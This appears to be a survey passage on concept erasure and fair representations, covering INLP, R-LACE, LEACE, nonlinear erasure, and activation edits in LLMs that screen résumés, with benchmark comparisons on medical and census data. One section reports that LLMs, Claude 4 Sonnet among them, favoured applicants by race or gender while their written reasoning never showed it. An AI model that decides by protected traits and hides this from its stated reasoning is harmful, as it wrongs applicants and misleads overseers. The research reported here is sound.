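Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) showed that most of the gender information remains after the edit. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, as measured before the edit, and clustered their edited vectors into two groups without using gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words to predict the gender association of 4,000 others. The table includes a second method, which trains new vectors with gender concentrated in one coordinate and then drops that coordinate.

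| Method | Test | Accuracy on ordinary vectors | Accuracy on edited vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Clustering | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Gender in one coordinate | Clustering | 100% | 85.6% |
| Gender in one coordinate | Classifier | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Their explanation is that removing one direction hardly changes the distances between words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A model that screens résumés could learn to favor men through such words. The tests used the words with the strongest original bias, so a typical word probably reveals less about gender.

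### Removing directions until none helps

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learned the directions from data instead of choosing word pairs by hand. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats two steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict S from the vectors, and call its weights w.
2. Remove the direction w from every vector: z ← z − (w·z / w·w) · w. The classifier's score w·z is now zero for everyone.

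The owner stops when a new linear classifier does no better than guessing. On GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, a linear classifier could initially tell male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten hand-picked differences, such as she − he, lowered it only to 80.7%.

After the 35 rounds, a neural network with one hidden layer was still 85.0% accurate. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, the kind of classifier Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than guessing, so an owner who tested with it alone would have missed the leak.

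The team also applied INLP to Bias in Bios, which contains about 393,000 short biographies of people in 28 professions. BERT, a language model from Google, turned each biography into a vector, and a linear classifier predicted the profession. Within a profession, the classifier correctly identified a larger share of one gender than of the other. INLP reduced the root mean square of this gap across professions from 0.184 to 0.095, but it also lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%.

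INLP lowered accuracy more when S and Y were strongly correlated. In an experiment on tweets, S was the tweet's dialect (African American or Standard American English) and Y was its sentiment. When one dialect made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, INLP reduced the gap from 0.45 to 0.15 but lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%.

### A game between two linear players

INLP removes the direction that the current classifier uses, which need not be the one whose removal hurts all linear classifiers most. R-LACE, which Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, looks for that direction by solving

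min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(S, θ·Pz)

P removes a fixed number of directions, and θ is a linear predictor of S. This resembles adversarial training, but the problem is much more manageable because P and θ are both linear. R-LACE lets P remove directions partially during training because the set of exact projections is not convex.

R-LACE needed to remove only one direction from BERT's vectors, while INLP needed about 100. On the data in the next table, always guessing the more common gender would be 53.5% accurate.

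| Vectors | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession | Gap between genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unedited | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP, 100 directions removed | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE, one direction removed | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| BERT trained further to predict professions | 96.9% | 85.1% | 0.123 |
| The same, with a neural network adversary | 99.6% | 84.9% | 0.128 |
| Trained further without an adversary, then R-LACE | 54.6% | 85.1% | 0.117 |

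The adversary used in training ended up with accuracy close to chance, but new attackers recovered gender almost perfectly, an even larger leak than Elazar and Goldberg had found. R-LACE removed the information linear attackers could use with almost no loss of accuracy, but the gap between genders shrank by only a quarter on the original BERT vectors and barely at all after further training. R-LACE also protects only against linear attackers, and two nonlinear attackers were more than 90% accurate on GloVe vectors edited with it.

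*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* reached a similar result in 2022 without a game. Its method removes only the direction from one group's mean to the other's. This protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbors less.

### LEACE and the equal-means theorem

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why removing one direction is enough. They proved that Z has the same mean in every group if and only if no linear classifier can predict S from Z with a lower loss than a constant predictor. The theorem covers all losses that are convex in the prediction, including cross-entropy and squared error.

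Suppose first that the group means are equal. A linear predictor's average output in a group is its output at that group's mean. For a convex loss, the average loss within each group is at least the loss at the average output (Jensen's inequality), so replacing each representation with its group's mean cannot raise the loss. Since the means are equal, the predictor then gives the same output for everyone.

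For the converse, suppose the best linear predictor under cross-entropy is constant. It then gives everyone the probability π, the share of people in group 1. At the optimum, the gradient with respect to the weights is zero. That gradient is π(1 − π) times the difference between the group means, so the means must be equal.

Many edits equalize the means. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, in mean squared distance, among all edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. It first rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, then removes the direction in which the group means differ, and finally undoes the rescaling. For two groups, the formula simplifies to

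r(z) = z − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − m) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] · δ

where m is the overall mean, δ the difference between the group means and Σ the covariance matrix of Z.

Belrose and colleagues give an example with four equally common vectors:

| Original z | Group | Second coordinate set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
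| (−1, −2) | 0 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The group means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so δ = (0, 2) and m = (0, 0). The coordinates have variances of 1 and 2 and a covariance of 1, so δᵀΣ⁻¹ = (−2, 2) and δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = 4. For the first vector, the fraction is (−2 · 1 + 2 · 2) / 4 = 0.5. LEACE subtracts 0.5 · (0, 2), leaving (1, 1).

Setting the second coordinate to zero also equalizes the means, but the average squared change is 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. LEACE changes the vectors less because the first coordinate, which carries no information about the group, partly predicts the second, and LEACE keeps that predictable part. In this example, the edited vectors have the same distribution in both groups, so no attacker can recover S from them, but in general LEACE guarantees only equal means.

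### What later classifiers can still recover

As the 2013 prototype model showed, equal means do not ensure parity once a user applies a threshold. Equal means also do not limit how often a linear classifier guesses S correctly, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose everyone in group 0 has z = 0, while three quarters of group 1 have z = 1 and the rest have z = −3. Both means are zero, so LEACE changes nothing. A threshold of 0.5 then correctly classifies everyone in group 0 and 75% of group 1, a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUC, which is 0.75 in this example.

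*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) therefore also studied protection measured by accuracy. If the groups are equal in size and no linear attacker is more than ε above 50% accuracy, no linear yes-or-no classifier has a parity gap above 2ε. As with LAFTR, this is because the classifier's decisions can serve as guesses about S. Keeping the attacker's loss close to that of random guessing does not guarantee a small parity gap. An attacker that gives everyone's true group a probability of 0.51 has a loss of 0.673, close to the 0.693 of random guessing, but is right every time.

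The bound covers only yes-or-no decisions. A user who sorts people into more categories can recover more, even with linear scores. Take the earlier data in which income and savings are both high or both low in group 0, while one is high and the other low in group 1. Write high as +1 and low as −1, and suppose that a bank offers each applicant the loan product with the highest score:

| Product | Score | Who receives it | Group |
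|---|---|---|---|
| A | income + savings | Both high | 0 |
| B | savings − income | Low income, high savings | 1 |
| C | −income − savings | Both low | 0 |
| D | income − savings | High income, low savings | 1 |

If the four combinations are equally common, every score averages zero in both groups. No linear yes-or-no rule on these data has a parity gap above 0.5, but the choice of product still reveals everyone's group, because picking the highest of several linear scores is nonlinear.

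Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell tested this on biographies edited with R-LACE. They trained linear classifiers to sort people into the categories that best revealed gender, and four to eight categories were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. These categories no longer corresponded to professions, so the test shows what a hostile user could do. In their tests with pairs of professions, classifiers trained to predict the profession revealed much less about gender.

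An ordinary user can also undo part of the benefit by training a new classifier. Belrose and colleagues first applied LEACE to BERT's vectors of the biographies without retraining the profession classifier. The gap between genders fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they trained a new classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. The second result matters more to a data owner because users of a released representation train their own models.

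One likely reason is that the gap compares men and women within each profession, whereas LEACE equalizes their mean representations across all professions. Equal means overall do not ensure equal means among people with the same label, just as demographic parity does not ensure equalized odds. INLP partly addresses this by training each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also considers a constraint within each task class.

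### Nonlinear erasure and its cost

Belrose and colleagues doubted that any edit to the vectors could stop every nonlinear attacker without destroying useful information, unless the owner knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the vectors could contain S in encrypted form. They also noted that edits designed for one kernel had not protected well against others.

Later methods try to match the groups' whole distributions instead of their means. LEOPARD, from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), does this by projecting the vectors onto a smaller space. The owner chooses how many dimensions to keep. Removing a few dimensions can make S much harder to recover, but strong protection often requires removing many. Beyond some point, removing more barely improves protection and makes the remaining representation considerably less useful.

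*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) measures this trade-off throughout the erasure process instead of only at the end. Obliviator removes nonlinear dependence on S in repeated small steps. It achieved better trade-offs on vectors from more capable language models, which the paper attributes to a cleaner separation of S from other information in those vectors.

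In October 2026, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reported a better trade-off than Obliviator's, using an autoencoder. The method needs no labels Y, so it suits an owner who doesn't know the user's task. Its theoretical guarantees concern the whole population, whereas FARE's certificates also account for finite-sample error.

### Edits inside a model that screens job applicants

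The edits described so far change a vector that the owner passes on. One can also edit the vectors inside a language model, called activations, which each layer computes for every token (a word or part of a word) and passes to the next layer. Belrose and colleagues did this by applying LEACE to one layer after another, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits had changed. Removing information about parts of speech from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its loss in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no effect.

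Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied a related edit to models that decide whether to interview job applicants. They gave the models real information technology résumés and changed only the names, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between otherwise identical résumés. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, and they averaged the results over the four.

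With simple prompts, the four open models tested had racial biases below 2 percentage points. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the bias of Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black applicants. Commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also became biased, by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Wherever bias appeared, it favored Black over White applicants and women over men.

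The bias was not visible in the models' written reasoning. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, but neither appeared in its reasoning.

The edit uses activations from a separate, synthetic set of decision scenarios. At each layer, the researchers took the difference between two groups' average activations, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction u, and let b be the midpoint between the two group averages along u. For every token, the edit replaces the activation v with

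v′ = v − (v·u − b) · u

If the two groups' averages along the direction u are 1 and 3, the edit sets every activation's value along u to 2. The researchers edited one direction for race and one for gender.

With the edit, bias was typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, including when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The edit also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black or a predominantly White college, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the directions. They reported that an earlier edit by Nguyen and Tan had removed only about half of the racial bias in two smaller models and worked poorly with new prompts.

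To check for lost ability, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

On prompts without bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. Setting the component along u to zero instead of the midpoint severely damaged the Gemma-3 models. The four edited models, which date from 2024 and 2025, responded differently to zeroing, which is a reason to test the edit again on any newer model.

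The theory behind LEACE doesn't explain the success of Karvonen and Marks's edit. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a concept's direction from activations is the same as LEACE if the activations have mean zero, equal variances and no correlations. Karvonen and Marks used rescaled coordinates to find the direction u, but removed u from the original activations. If the group means differ by (2, 2) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, u points along (2, 1). After the edit, the means still differ by (−0.4, 0.8), which a linear attacker could use. Even if the means were equal, the model's remaining layers might recover S because they are nonlinear.

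The evidence is about the models' decisions, which are what matter to an applicant. It covers two racial groups, two genders and prompts without detailed job descriptions. The résumés in each pair differed only in cues to race or gender, so equal interview rates were compatible with accurate decisions. Among real applicants, average qualifications may differ between groups, so a model that ignores these cues can still produce unequal interview rates.

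## 2020 to 2026: comparisons with ordinary training, and a causal explanation

Hiding S is worthwhile only if it leads to better decisions than simpler methods. The simplest is ordinary training, which fits a model to make as few errors as possible and ignores fairness. Someone who controls the final classifier can also constrain its training or give each group its own threshold.

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) cites four comparisons from 2021 to 2023, three of them on medical data. According to the paper, all four found that methods that hide S consistently did worse than ordinary training or other fairness methods. The most recent, the medical imaging benchmark MEDFAIR by Zong and co-authors, also found no statistically meaningful differences among the methods that hide S.

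These studies tested whether the methods improve predictions. Comparisons that also score fairness give a more mixed picture.

### Faces and census records

*FairSplit* divides the coordinates of a representation into two parts. The classifier receives only one part, while training pushes information about S into the other. The experiments follow the protocol of the Fair Fairness Benchmark, which Han and co-authors published in 2023. For each method, the researchers tried many settings, discarded those whose average precision on validation data was below 95% of that achieved by ordinary training, and kept the one with the smallest parity gap. Average precision measures how well a model ranks people with positive labels above the rest.

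The table shows results for six of the nine methods on Adult, with gender as S. The equalized-odds gap has a maximum of 2, as in LAFTR's results.

| Method | Average precision | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Largest parity gap at any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.7% | 0.194 | 0.182 | 0.366 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 72.8% | 0.061 | 0.253 | 0.167 |
| HSIC penalty on predictions | 73.0% | 0.019 | 0.311 | 0.112 |
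| Penalty on the largest gap (DiffMCDP) | 73.6% | 0.030 | 0.284 | 0.110 |
| MMD test on the representation (MMD-B-Fair) | 73.1% | 0.037 | 0.268 | 0.150 |
| FairSplit | 72.9% | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.198 |

The selection rule probably explains most of the loss in precision, since 95% of 76.7% is 72.9%. More importantly, every fairness method except FairSplit had a larger equalized-odds gap than ordinary training, so someone who cares about equal error rates would have done better with ordinary training than with any of those methods.

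According to the paper, FairSplit's predicted scores on Adult cluster in a narrow range below 0.5. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the model therefore predicts a low income for nearly everyone, which makes both gaps small. With a different threshold, the parity gap can reach 0.198, which is larger than with either penalty on predictions.

On CelebA, where the task was to predict whether someone had labeled a face "attractive", the parity gap was 0.528 with ordinary training and 0.183 with FairSplit. DiffMCDP, which isn't designed to hide S in the representation, had a gap of 0.204 with about the same precision as FairSplit, while MMD-B-Fair had a gap of 0.371. Trying to hide S in the representation therefore had no consistent advantage for the task used in training.

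The loss in predictive performance depended heavily on how much base rates differed between groups. In a controlled experiment that widened this difference from 5 to 45 percentage points, FairSplit's loss of average precision grew from 0.9 to 6.7 points.

### A model that can hide any chosen column

A tabular foundation model is a network trained once on many tables. Given labeled rows and new ones, it predicts the missing labels without further training. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* introduces FairTFM, which learns from 300,000 synthetic tables. For each table, the training procedure picks a random column as S and uses gradient reversal to hide it in the representations of the new rows. A bank can then mark gender as the protected column in its labeled data and doesn't need to know the gender of new applicants.

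The researchers tested FairTFM on 120 tasks from US census records, one for each combination of five prediction problems, three protected attributes and eight states. They also tested it on 12 tasks from other sources, including Adult, COMPAS and German credit. In the table, λ is the weight on hiding S, and XGBoost is a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

| Model | Accuracy, 120 tasks | Parity gap, 120 tasks | Accuracy, 12 tasks | Parity gap, 12 tasks |
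|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, a foundation model with no fairness term | 77.0% | 0.121 | 79.3% | 0.097 |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 0.116 | 78.0% | 0.100 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 0.107 | 78.4% | 0.099 |
| XGBoost with a parity constraint | Not reported | Not reported | 77.7% | 0.062 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.077 | 75.2% | 0.049 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 0.059 | 70.8% | 0.011 |

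TabPFNv2.5 and FairTFM differ in more than the fairness term, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of hiding S. A cleaner test used the same small network and synthetic data, with and without the fairness components. Across ten tasks, the version with these components, at λ = 0.7, had very similar accuracy to the version without them and smaller parity and equalized-odds gaps.

The parity constraint lowered XGBoost's accuracy by only 0.3 points. FairTFM with λ = 0.7 reduced the gap further, but was 2.8 points less accurate than unconstrained XGBoost. The constraint also lowered XGBoost's AUC from 0.803 to about 0.70, while FairTFM kept an AUC of 0.803. The AUC comparison puts the constrained model at a disadvantage, because it picks at random among several classifiers and so produces poor scores for ranking people.

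FairTFM's practical advantage is that one model handled all 12 tasks. The comparison with constraints required 1,188 training jobs, with 33 settings for each task and three runs for each setting.

Its representations also hid the protected attribute fairly well from an attacker. On income data from Alabama, an XGBoost attacker predicted the attribute with an average AUC of 0.783 from the original records, 0.746 from the ordinary network's representations and 0.542 from FairTFM's with λ = 25. Guessing would give 0.5. New XGBoost classifiers trained on FairTFM's representations had a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than those trained on the 2013 prototype model's.

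### Separate thresholds for each group

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, compare encoders with the kind of correction that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, a separate threshold for each group. They first derive a limit that applies to every method. Let t and f be a classifier's true and false positive rates within one group, ε its parity gap, and ρ the larger of the differences between groups in these two rates. If base rates differ, then in each group

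|t − f| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |b₀ − b₁|

The difference t − f measures how well decisions distinguish positive from negative labels, and it is zero for random guessing. On Adult, where base rates differ by 0.199, t − f can be at most 0.25 for a classifier with ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.03. If ε and ρ are both zero, t must equal f, so an encoder that achieves both invariance and conditional invariance removes everything that predicts Y.

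The experiments used Adult, COMPAS and Californian census records. Matsui Smola and Smola trained Edwards and Storkey's adversarial encoder, the Variational Fair Autoencoder and the prototype model with a range of fairness weights, then fitted a logistic regression to each representation. Most results fell well below the limit. Randomized thresholds for each group reached the limit, up to the most informative decisions that exactly equal error rates allow. Constrained training came close to these results when it allowed only small violations.

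This is strong evidence against using these encoders for a single known task, but the comparison favors thresholds in two ways. The researchers chose the thresholds to maximize t − f, the same quantity they used to compare the methods. Separate thresholds also require knowing each applicant's group at decision time, which may be impossible or illegal.

### Effectiveness and harmlessness

Jones and colleagues ask whether hiding S can make predictions better for the groups, instead of just more equal. Their account divides the input X into two parts. The task features X_T are those that the condition of interest causes, such as the pixels that show a skin lesion. The group features X_S are those that group membership causes, such as skin pigmentation. They call a dataset unbiased if X_S adds nothing to the prediction of Y once X_T is known:

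P(Y | X_T, X_S) = P(Y | X_T)

They then define two goals for a fair representation. Write Z_fair for that representation and Z_ord for the one that ordinary training would produce.

- **Effectiveness** means that Z_fair removes group information that ordinary training would have kept: on the training data, I(S; Z_ord) > I(S; Z_fair) = 0.
- **Harmlessness** means that Z_fair keeps everything useful for the task: on the test data, I(Y; Z_fair) = I(Y; X_T, X_S).

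Their theorem says that no representation can achieve both when the training and test data have the same distribution. The proof assumes that ordinary training uses exactly the features that help predict Y and ignores the rest. It has four steps:

1. X_S carries information about S, so a representation that is independent of S can depend only on X_T.
2. If the training data were unbiased, X_T would be enough to predict Y. Ordinary training would then ignore X_S, leaving no group information to remove. Effectiveness therefore requires biased training data.
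3. By the chain rule, I(Y; X_T, X_S) = I(Y; X_T) + I(Y; X_S | X_T). Since Z_fair depends only on X_T, it contains at most I(Y; X_T). Harmlessness therefore requires the last term to be zero, which means that the test data are unbiased.
4. If the two datasets have the same distribution, they cannot be biased and unbiased at once.

Most benchmarks split one dataset at random into training and test data, so both have the same distribution. Jones and colleagues argue that the poor results in earlier comparisons were therefore to be expected.

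### A gap in the proof

The first step of the proof does not always hold. A representation can use X_S and still be independent of S if it uses X_S to cancel a group difference in X_T. Zhang and colleagues' 2018 simulation of adversarial debiasing had already produced a score like this.

Suppose half of each group is ill, and X_T is a measurement that reads one unit higher for everyone in group 1. Let X_S equal S.

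| Ill (Y) | Group (S) | X_T | X_S | X_T − X_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The data are biased in Jones and colleagues' sense, because a reading of 1 indicates illness in group 0 and health in group 1. Yet Z = X_T − X_S identifies every ill patient and is independent of S. If ordinary training produced a representation that contained both X_T and X_S, replacing it with Z would be effective and harmless, even if the training and test distributions were identical.

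The example depends on the groups having equal base rates of illness. The bound on errors under demographic parity implies that if the rates differed, a Z that predicted illness perfectly could not be independent of S.

In every case, Z is computed from X, so it cannot contain more information about Y than X does. With enough data and a well-trained model, hiding S therefore cannot improve the best achievable accuracy on data like the training data. With too little data, hiding S might help by discouraging the model from relying on accidental patterns. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it matters for large models trained on large datasets.

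### Three sources of bias

The theorem leaves room for a benefit when the training data are biased and the population that the model will serve is not. Jones and colleagues describe three ways in which training data can become biased, and Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give a medical example of each:

| Source of bias | What differs between groups | Example |
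|---|---|---|
| Presentation | How the same condition appears in X | Inconsistent referral rules mean that one area's patients get their scans at a later stage of disease |
| Prevalence | How common the condition is | Unequal access to healthcare makes a disease more common in one group |
| Annotation | How people or software assign labels | A language model labels radiology reports less reliably in some languages than in others |

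Any of these kinds of difference can be legitimate. If a disease is more common in one sex for biological reasons, a diagnostic model should probably use that fact. Jones and Glocker stress that the data cannot show whether a difference is legitimate, because opposing causal explanations can fit the same dataset equally well. They call this the "no fair lunch" problem. Someone with knowledge of the field has to decide which differences the model should ignore.

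### Experiments on medical images

Jones and colleagues tested the theory on two datasets of chest X-rays, two of skin images and one of retinal images. Each task was to detect disease, with sex, age, race or skin type as S, which gave 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. They treated the original datasets as unbiased and created three biased versions of each by changing the data for half of the ill patients in one group. In one version they reduced the sharpness of these patients' images, in another they removed the patients, and in the third they labeled them as healthy.

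They compared ordinary training with an adversarial method and with Zhao, Coston and colleagues' conditional method, which uses a separate adversary for each label. They ran each combination five times, training 660 models in total.

When trained and tested on the original data, the adversarial method was about as accurate as ordinary training or less accurate, for both groups and in all 11 combinations. This result only partly supports the theory, which also predicts that hiding S will reduce accuracy when the training and test data contain the same bias. The test did not include that case.

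They then trained on the biased versions and tested on the original data. The adversarial method improved accuracy for the altered group only when the bias came from blurrier images and the images clearly revealed group membership. It helped little when the bias came from missing patients or wrong labels. When images revealed little about group membership, it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups. The conditional method showed the same pattern.

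One likely reason for the poor results with missing patients is that removing them changes the base rates. If 20% of each group is ill and half of the ill patients in group 1 are removed, 11% of the patients left in that group are ill. A representation that identifies illness correctly then has different distributions in the two groups, and the adversary penalizes it. Reducing sharpness doesn't change the base rates. But this doesn't explain why the conditional method, which allows different base rates, did no better.

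### How clearly an image reveals the group

Jones and Glocker report how well a classifier could predict each attribute from the images. The AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal images to 0.986 for sex in one of the X-ray datasets. It was above 0.9 for every attribute they tested on X-rays.

This matters because a model's prediction for an image x is in effect an average over the groups:

P(Y | x) = Σ_s P(Y | x, s) · P(s | x)

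If x reveals the group, the model can learn a separate rule for each group and reproduce any errors in that group's labels. Otherwise, it must apply one rule to everyone. Suppose a certain lesion always means disease, but the training labels wrongly call 60% of such cases in group 1 healthy. A model that recognizes the group learns a probability of disease of 0.4 for these cases in group 1 and misses the disease. If the groups are the same size, a model that cannot recognize the group learns 0.7 for everyone with the lesion and detects the disease.

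An experiment supports this explanation. The researchers labeled a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy, trained ten models on these labels and ten on the original ones, and tested them all on the original labels. Where the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. As the AUC increased, the mislabeled group tended to lose more accuracy.

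The result suggests that hiding the group should help against biased labels when the group is easy to identify from the images. That makes the adversarial method's weak results on wrong labels harder to explain. Jones and colleagues point out that an encoder whose output is independent of S doesn't necessarily recover X_T. Adversarial training can make S hard to predict by damaging the task features too, especially when the same features carry information about both the group and the task.

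This account also helps explain conflicting results on ordinary images. Adversarial methods had worked on handwritten digits with artificial colors, where color is easy to detect and separate from shape. But they failed in Wang and colleagues' test with color and grayscale photographs, where features useful for recognizing objects also revealed color.

### What accuracy comparisons leave out

The theorem concerns predictive performance, but researchers originally developed fair representations to enforce parity. Jones and colleagues take no position on whether parity is a legitimate aim. An employer or regulator who values equal selection rates in themselves may accept less accurate predictions, so the theorem gives them no reason to stop using fair representations. They do need to check whose predictions get worse, because some methods achieve equality by reducing performance for one group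 or for everyone. Jones and colleagues, citing Petersen and co-authors among others, think this "levelling down" is likely to be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

Biased labels also weaken the accuracy comparisons, because a random split puts the same errors into the training and test data. Testing on unbiased data would be better, but such data are rarely available, and Jones and colleagues add that anyone who had them could train on them directly. This objection is weaker when the unbiased sample is large enough for testing but too small for training, as it might be if doctors carefully rechecked a few hundred diagnoses.

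The comparisons with constraints and thresholds also assume that one party controls the final classifier. A credit bureau that releases data to many banks cannot adjust classifiers the banks have not yet built. The bureau needs to test whether a representation built for one task makes later classifiers fairer.

FairSplit ran such a test on CelebA. It kept three large image models unchanged and trained a small network on each one's output to predict high cheekbones while hiding gender. It then froze each small network and trained a new linear classifier on its representation to predict whether a person was young. This second step used no information about gender.

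| Image model | Parity gap, ordinary training | Parity gap, FairSplit | Average precision, ordinary training | Average precision, FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.214 | 0.091 | 96.5% | 93.1% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.234 | 0.122 | 96.6% | 93.6% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 0.235 | 0.091 | 95.2% | 90.9% |

The parity gap fell by about half or more on a task that the encoder had not been trained on. A bank that used a linear classifier and did not want to discriminate would benefit in the same way. But a neural network attacker recovered gender from the first model's FairSplit representation with 97.2% balanced accuracy, so a hostile user could produce a parity gap of at least 0.94.
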